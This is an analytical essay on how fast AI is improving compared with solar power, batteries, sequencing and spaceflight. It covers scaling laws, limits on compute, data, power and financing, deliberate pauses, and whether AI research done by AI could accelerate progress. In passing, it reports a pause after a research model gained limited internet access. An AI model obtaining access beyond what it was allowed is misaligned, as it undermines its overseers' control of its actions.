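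Harry Jones of NASA found in 2018 that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit had stayed near $18,500 from 1970 to 2000, before SpaceX's Falcon 9 brought it down to about $2,700. SpaceX's list price for a launch then rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2025, which is a slight fall after adjusting for inflation.

Turned into gains per year, with costs expressed as what a dollar buys, the records look like this:

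| Technology | What improves | Period | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Answers per dollar, at GPT-4's level on science questions | 2023–2025 | about 3,900% (40-fold) |
| AI | Task length in human time, at 50% success | from 2023 | about 590% (7-fold) |
| AI | Perplexity on OpenAI's code (lower is better) | February–November 2026 | about 17% |
| AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | November 2025–November 2026 | 20 points |
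| DNA sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2007–2011 | about 450% |
| DNA sequencing | Genomes per dollar | 2015–2022 | about 14% |
| Nvidia's largest processor | Transistors | 2014–2024 | about 40% |
| Solar power | Kilowatt-hours per dollar, new large plants | 2010–2023 | about 20% |
| Batteries | Kilowatt-hours of storage per dollar | 2013–2024 | about 19% |
| Space launch | Kilograms to low orbit per dollar | 2000–2018 | about 11% |

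The battery row is a rough check on the patent method, which estimated that non-aqueous batteries and fuel cells improve by 13.3% a year. That estimate is too low, but not wildly so. Sequencing shows that any of these rates can fall quickly. For four years it improved almost as fast as AI's time horizon does now, but soon afterwards it was improving more slowly than solar power.

The AI rows range from 17% to 3,900%, and much of that spread comes from the choice of unit. For example, the change in Tier 4 scores from 5% to 97.6% is a 20-fold rise in correct answers, a 40-fold fall in errors (from 95% to 2.4%), and a rise of about 770-fold in the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The 17% for perplexity is small next to the figure for solar power, but nobody knows how much ability a given fall in perplexity should bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of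 AI, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

The choice of benchmarks also favours skills in which AI is about to improve. A test is useful to its makers only if current models fail most of it and better ones might pass, so they write questions just beyond the reach of today's AI and replace them once models catch up. Solar power, by contrast, is measured in kilowatt-hours, a unit chosen for reasons unrelated to how soon solar panels would improve.

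Finally, the table lists physical technologies other than processors by cost, which can improve at a different rate from capability. A dollar bought about 20% more solar electricity each year, but the share of sunlight that a typical panel converts rose from about 15% to 22% between 2010 and 2024, less than 3% a year. In AI, the price of a fixed ability can fall sharply while the best models remain expensive to run.

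Comparing cost with cost and capability with capability is fairer. Even the slowest of Epoch's price trends, a 9-fold drop per year, is faster than the fall in sequencing costs during its best four years. AI's time horizon grows by about 590% a year, while the crewed speed record rose 20% a year during the race to the Moon. The capability comparison is weaker because an hour of task length is a much stranger unit than a mile per hour.

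### Do the gains appear in real work?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and clean-energy investor, thinks the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

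Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies that OpenAI's AI could reliably do work that takes a person about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes. These ratios compare the companies' models with the estimated frontier, whereas the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each model with its own benchmark estimate, so the larger ratios do not show that the gap quadrupled.

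Naam's post also lists three objections from critics, including that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons and that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two companies. The first objection matters because the long horizons in the comparison are extrapolated from index scores.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, could explain a good deal. Staff sometimes ask for things that can't be done or leave out information that a model needs. If 15% of requests were like this, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no model could reach 80%. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

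The human times may also differ. METR reported in 2025 that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular programmers to fix the same problems in its own code. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time their own experienced staff would need, and the benchmark times came from people new to the code, a 33-fold gap could shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. A real gap would probably remain, as METR's poor results on judgment also suggest.

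For the speed test, the growth of real horizons matters more than how far they fall below benchmark horizons. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would grow at the same rate. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR's trend would have nearly doubled it. This is direct evidence that benchmarks may overstate the rate of progress, but it comes from one company over four months. Staff may also have given better models harder and messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

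Benchmarks would have to greatly exaggerate AI's progress, though, for physical technologies to be improving as fast. Even if each measured doubling of the time horizon were worth only a tenth of a real doubling, AI would still improve by about 21% a year, roughly the rate for solar power and batteries. AI is therefore very probably improving faster than the physical technologies in the table, judging by their latest rates, at least in coding, mathematics and other work with checkable answers.

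It is harder to tell whether AI is improving faster than other software. In the units that Singh and colleagues use, the time horizon grows about 194% a year, which would place AI seventh on their list, behind network management and several kinds of network security. AI is probably the fastest-improving technology today, but the evidence for putting it ahead of all other software is weak because nobody has published comparable rates for those domains since 2015.

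## What could make progress in AI slow down?

AI developers have achieved much of their rapid progress by using more computing power. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the cost of a training run has grown 3.5-fold a year. Neither trend can last long. Whether AI keeps its lead over other fields depends on when these trends slow and how fast AI improves afterwards.

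### Why each gain costs so much more compute

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to the resources its developers put into training. The usual form is a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and L∞ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. Researchers find the constants a and α by training many models of different sizes. Only the second term can shrink, and halving it requires 2^(1/α) times as much compute.

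OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that α, the exponent relating a model's loss to its training compute, was about 0.05. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that at this value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. If compute grew fivefold every year, developers would need 8.6 years to reach that level, and a single training run would then cost nearly 50,000 times as much as at the start.

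The 2020 formula left out the irreducible loss, L∞, so it treated all of the loss as reducible. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included it in 2022, and their results imply an exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes only about 100 times the compute. With either exponent, each further cut of the same percentage multiplies the required compute by the same factor. A developer who adds a fixed amount of compute each year, instead of multiplying it, soon sees very little improvement from each addition.

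### How algorithms and reinforcement learning have helped

Better methods have the same effect as more compute. If this year's methods need half as much compute as last year's to reach a given result, one chip can now do what previously took two.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5-fold a year by a method that also counts improvements made after pretraining, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.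 Actual compute has grown fivefold a year, so these estimates imply that effective compute has grown 9- to 17-fold a year.

In their largest test runs, Patel and Han used about one fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest known training run. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for big models, and that the main value of better designs was making enormous training runs possible. But efficiency gains don't seem to have run out. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million.

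Reinforcement learning has improved what models can do without lowering their pretraining loss, and it was cheap to expand at first. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can spend ten times as much on it and raise the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the whole model 5.5 times as expensive to train.

Gains from reinforcement learning may depend on pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and later training as what lets the model use it. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that training for reasoning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If that is right, reinforcement learning cannot make up for stalled pretraining indefinitely. It can apparently do so for at least two years,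 since OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly moved.

### When the inputs run short

The dates below are when each trend would reach its limit if it continued. Growth would probably slow earlier, because one company is unlikely to get as much electricity as the United States uses.

| Input | Growth per year | Limit ahead | Date at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
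| Length of training runs | 1.4-fold | About nine months | 2027 |
| Text for pretraining | about 2.2-fold | All unique text on the indexed web | about 2029 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 1% of world output | 2029 |
| Compute in the largest run | 5-fold | Forecast supply of chips | about 2030 |
| OpenAI's electrical capacity | 3-fold | Average US electricity use | end of 2030 |
| Cost of the largest run | 3.5-fold | 1% of world output | 2031 |

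Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worth it, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

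There may be enough chips for training runs to keep growing for a few more years. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that manufacturers could supply enough by 2030 for a run of about 9 × 10²⁹ calculations. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. If runs grew fivefold each year from there, they would reach the forecast limit in early 2030.

The leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. Sales of new computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year,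 down from about sixfold in 2023.

Memory chips are already in short supply. The fast memory beside AI processors makes up 63% of the processors' component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. AI orders and supply agreements take about half of all available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, December 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost 29% more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall by about 14%. This suggests that AI companies are outbidding phone makers, so the shortage is raising the price of AI but has not yet stopped its growth. Companies are also getting more work out of each chip. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

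Electricity supply and building times could slow progress in AI. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. If capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

Larger projects also take longer. A company can rent a few thousand processors almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute makes a project take about a year longer, and that investors want to see returns from one stage before they fund the next. It therefore moved its estimate for the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

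That slowdown hasn't appeared yet. The forecast was based on OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but by November 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Builders can also work much faster than usual. For example, xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But the longest delay in the forecast, for building new chip factories, is still to come.

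**Data.** Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer who multiplies compute by five should use about 2.2 times as much text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, roughly 18 times as much. If the amount of training text grew 2.2-fold a year, developers would use all of the indexed web's text by about the end of 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a similar date.

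The true limit could come sooner, because much of the web is junk, or later, because developers can reuse good text, add images and video, and have models write new training text. Patel and Han did not test how well model-written text works, though they say they have no particular reason to think it will fail. Reinforcement learning needs practice problems more than prose, and computers can generate and check huge numbers of these problems in mathematics and programming. Data therefore looks like a more serious limit in subjects where computers can't check answers.

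### When would one training run cost 1% of world output?

The cost trend here starts with Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. An H100, the Nvidia processor that the industry uses as a unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 30% of that in practice. Training Grok 4 would therefore take about 460 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $0.93 billion in mid-2025 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

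World output was about $117 trillion that year. If it grows 3% a year after inflation and the cost of the largest run keeps multiplying by 3.5, the run reaches 1% of output after

t = ln(0.01 × 117,000 / 0.93) / ln(3.5 / 1.03) ≈ 5.8 years

with both amounts in billions of dollars. That is the spring of 2031.

| Mid-year | Cost of largest run | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.93 billion | 0.0008% |
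| 2027 | $11 billion | 0.009% |
| 2029 | $140 billion | 0.1% |
| 2030 | $490 billion | 0.4% |
| 2031 | $1.7 trillion | 1.2% |

The starting cost hardly affects the date. If the run cost half as much, the crossing would come seven months later.

Money will probably run short before 2031, because the largest training run is only part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs had reached almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If those costs kept quadrupling every year, they would pass 1% of world output in early 2029, well above the current revenue of any company in the world.

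There are some signs of financial strain. Epoch found in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year before, but it also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, The Next Web reported. An article in The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck and puts the cost of meeting projected demand for data centres by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion.

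Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the best case that funding for AI compute will last a while longer. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt: $34.5 billion for Google-designed AI chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so the lenders' confidence looks reasonable so far.

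However, most of that debt has a guarantor. Broadcom, which sells the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of it, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent only $4.5 billion for the chips without such a promise, and they charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. Suppliers can guarantee tens of billions of dollars this way, but hardly the trillions that the trend would require by the end of the decade.

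### How far would a slowdown set AI back?

Whitfill and colleagues published the most explicit estimate. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. Under these assumptions, if a company's compute grows more slowly, its training runs grow more slowly and its researchers find better algorithms more slowly.

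OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons both grew at roughly steady rates for years. Within this model, that implies a simple rule:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same algorithms, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. Ten times the compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold. On logarithmic scales, the trend was close to the straight line that the theory predicts, but it flattened a little at the top.

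They then applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In this projection, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and AI that can complete week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

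Evidence as of 2026 somewhat weakens the rule that AI progress follows growth in compute. METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, yet training compute has stayed on its fivefold trend. Something other than compute growth, probably reinforcement learning, must have contributed. The rule also excludes the possibility that AI systems replace human researchers and find better algorithms without much more compute.

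Even by this rule, a severe slowdown would be far from a stop. If spending on training never rose again, but performance per dollar of AI chips kept growing at 49% a year, as it has since 2023, training compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is a quarter of the present rate, so the time horizon would double about every 17 months, or grow roughly 60% a year. By comparison, solar power and batteries have recently improved by about 20% a year.

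AI could therefore slow down sharply and still lead, unless time horizons greatly exaggerate its progress. If each measured doubling represented only a tenth of a real one, AI would be improving about as fast as solar power today. The same freeze in spending would then reduce its rate to 5% a year, and it would lose the lead.

Epoch's *Trends in AI* says that growth in compute appears set to continue through 2030, but its May 2026 newsletter says that rapid scaling can't be sustained unless AI soon transforms the economy. The newsletter also says there is no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, without a huge commercial success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute.

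### Would the limits on transport apply to AI?

Progress in AI could slow because, under the scaling laws, each further cut in a model's loss multiplies the compute required. Rockets face a similar constraint, since each additional kilometre per second multiplies the mass needed at launch. A better algorithm would reduce the compute needed, much as a faster exhaust reduces the launch mass, and there is good reason to think much better algorithms are possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and learns a language from perhaps 100 million words, while models need trillions. Aircraft designers had no comparable example to suggest that faster flight was practical, since nothing in nature flies faster than sound.

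Supersonic travel also remained expensive, whereas the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least ninefold a year. Total spending on AI is still rising. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that usage was growing faster than costs were falling, and that nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies would still not fully meet demand. High prices could therefore stop customers from using AI for everything they would like, but this is much less serious than Concorde's problem, which was that most passengers didn't think the flight was worth the fare.

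Data centres are AI's closest match to the sonic boom. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry on nearly every one. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents are worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

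These votes should hinder AI less than the sonic boom hindered supersonic flight. Most airline routes pass over people, whereas a data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away, so a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. Moving takes time, though, and building times are already a constraint. Local opposition would do far more damage if it spread to whole states or to the power lines and gas plants that data centres need.

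Crewed spaceflight stalled when the US government lost interest in paying for it. AI depends much less on any government's budget, because private companies and their lenders pay for most of the chips. The nearest equivalent would be those lenders losing confidence, which could happen faster than the cuts to NASA's budget, which took nine years. But the data centres would remain, and another developer could buy a bankrupt company's chips at a discount.

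Progress could also slow if customers are satisfied with less capable models. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel asks whether language models will follow the same course as the 747 in Cegłowski's story. For some uses they probably will. Someone who wants help with an email gains little from a model that can also prove theorems, and will choose a cheaper one.

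Each doubling of an airliner's speed saves fewer hours than the last, but each doubling of an AI's time horizon lets it do work that it could not do before. A company that pays for a one-hour programming task may pay far more for a week-long one. The market in 2026 seems to fit this pattern. Rental prices for AI processors rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May. Demand could still level off if longer tasks turned out to need judgment that models lack. So far, the field as a whole seems to be limited by money rather than by customers being satisfied with the AI they have, which seems to limit only particular uses.

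### Slowing down on purpose

Developers or governments could also halt AI progress that was still technically possible. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, as Axios reported at the time. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Pauses this short hardly affect the trend. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, an 11-day pause leaves it about 6% shorter than it would have been.

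Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company, including OpenAI, would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but listed drawbacks. Developers who reached the limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, as Lorica notes, and could use the wait to find better training methods. A limit on loss alone might therefore slow pretraining much more than it slowed overall progress in AI.

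A legal ban would be harder to get around. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

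An American ban would not bind developers elsewhere. In October 2026 Epoch found that the best openly available model for cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. If that gap is typical, developers in other countries could soon reach the point where American developers had stopped. They might then advance more slowly, because many rely on American chips and learn from American models.

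A deliberate halt can in principle be reversed, but it can last for decades, as the American ban on supersonic flight over land has since 1973. If chips and methods kept improving while large AI training runs were banned, developers could apply several years of gains at once when the ban ended. gw explains OpenAI's sudden gains in pretraining in 2026 similarly, and thinks the company had both unused research and spare computing power to draw on. A ban that also covered AI research or new data centres would leave developers with far fewer gains to apply when it ended.

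## Can AI keep its own progress going by doing AI research?

People who expect AI to avoid the kind of slowdown seen in transport usually do so mainly because AI models can do AI research, whereas aeroplanes did not design faster aeroplanes. AI models already write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, AI might keep improving quickly even after money and chips run short.

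I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the classic version of this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and popularised the name "Singularity" for what would follow.

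Even if each machine can design a better one, as Good argued, each step doesn't necessarily take less time than the last. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, progress slows down.

### When does the loop speed up?

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing, and let R be all the research effort that has gone into that software so far. In suitable units,

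A = R^r

where r is the returns to research, the number of times A doubles when R doubles. Doubling A therefore means multiplying R by 2^(1/r).

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to A. Each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI researchers work through it twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

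2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each is slower. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in time per doubling | 11% shorter | none | 35% longer |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 7.2 years |
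| First ten doublings together | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the total time stays below 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, for any number of doublings. The same kind of curve led Stine to expect near-infinite travel speeds by 1982. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so some limit that isn't in the model would stop the process before month 55. But ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, would take just over three years.

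At r = 0.7 AI still improves itself, and the first five doublings take about five years. The next five take 22.

### Is r above 1?

Some published estimates of r are below 1 and others are above it. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, working with Epoch AI, estimated that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, though the second figure is much less certain. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow rapidly if r were 0.4 and accelerate explosively if it were 3.6.

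The estimates are this imprecise because nobody keeps a good record of research effort. Headcounts don't reflect differences in skill or access to chips, and companies usually keep their most valuable methods secret.

METR tried to measure how much work progress takes on one small public problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Two prolific contributors described how long their improvements took, and an AI judge estimated the effort behind others. Both methods gave about 16 hours of skilled work for each 1% improvement, and this figure had not obviously risen since January 2025. At that rate, halving the training time would take 69 such improvements, or about 1,100 hours. If the work per improvement stayed constant, that would favor self-improvement more than any fixed value of r, because in the formula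 each doubling needs more research than the last. METR found the stability surprising and called its estimates highly uncertain. The records also cover little more than a year, which may be too short to show a rise.

A high r is not enough by itself to make progress keep accelerating. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which makes r roughly 5. Yet chips did not improve at an ever-increasing rate. Engineers used existing chips to help design new ones, but people still did most of the research, and the number of researchers grew by only about 7% a year. AI could be different because the technology itself could supply the researchers.

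### Scarce compute for experiments

The model also includes researchers as the only input to research. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training AI models, which requires chips. If the number of chips were fixed, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists often represent this with a formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

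research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers might plausibly raise effort only 1.41-fold. The time per doubling of A would then change by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1/2) with each doubling. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, so progress would slow. It would accelerate only if r were above 2.

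In a harsher version, labour can't replace compute at all, and progress is only as fast as the supply of chips allows. However, better training methods can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, the same chips can run more experiments as A rises, so compute limits progress less. This works only if small experiments are informative, and some methods may show their value only in very large training runs.

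The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. In Epoch AI's analysis, an explosion therefore also depends on how quickly better technology raises this limit. If the limit rises too slowly, automating research can raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

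According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small team from METR, an outside group, looked for this loop inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working the hours of two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and it did not try the unreleased models itself.

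In the assessment it published on 5 November, METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
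| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

All the rows apply to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. The benchmark rows use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The public numbers alone are therefore much better evidence for a speed-up than for a doubling.

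METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

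Readers can't check how METR arrived at 80% because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster, which is a believable commercial reason for redacting it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, although Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*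 (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. People credited OpenAI's faster progress to its new reasoning models, not to coding agents, which were still poor at the time.

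This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's does. It also accounts for why OpenAI's progress did not double again when its staff got better coding agents. METR was in a better position to judge because it had seen internal figures on reinforcement learning. However, its reasons for naming AI as the cause are among the material Anthropic removed.

The shape of Anthropic's curve doesn't settle whether AI can sustain its own progress either. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a sudden jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. Part of the gain would then be a single jump, which AI research done by AI might not repeat.

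It is reasonable to accept that Anthropic sped up on tasks whose answers can be graded. AI assistance very likely contributed, given how much of the work it now does. The claim that it contributed four-fifths of the speedup depends on trusting METR.

### Anthropic's measures of automated research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well those models rated it.

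Even if the 26% figure is accurate, AI doing that share of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) if it had no effect on the rest, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. For AI to account for most of a doubling, it must also be greatly speeding up the work that people still lead.

Code output has grown much faster than that. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was over 45 times the 2024 level, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. The two counts may differ somewhat in method, but nothing else at the company rose nearly sixfold in a quarter. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

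Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how producing eight times as much code would affect research as a whole. If the code were as good and as concise as before, researchers' output would more than double in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

Staff estimates are higher. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In METR's (2026) spring survey of AI tool users, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Such a gap can arise when people finish many more small tasks but not much more of the work that matters.

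Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter test for claims about productivity gains from AI. If the gain is fourfold, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in exchange for having each technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely with the Mythos model of the time.

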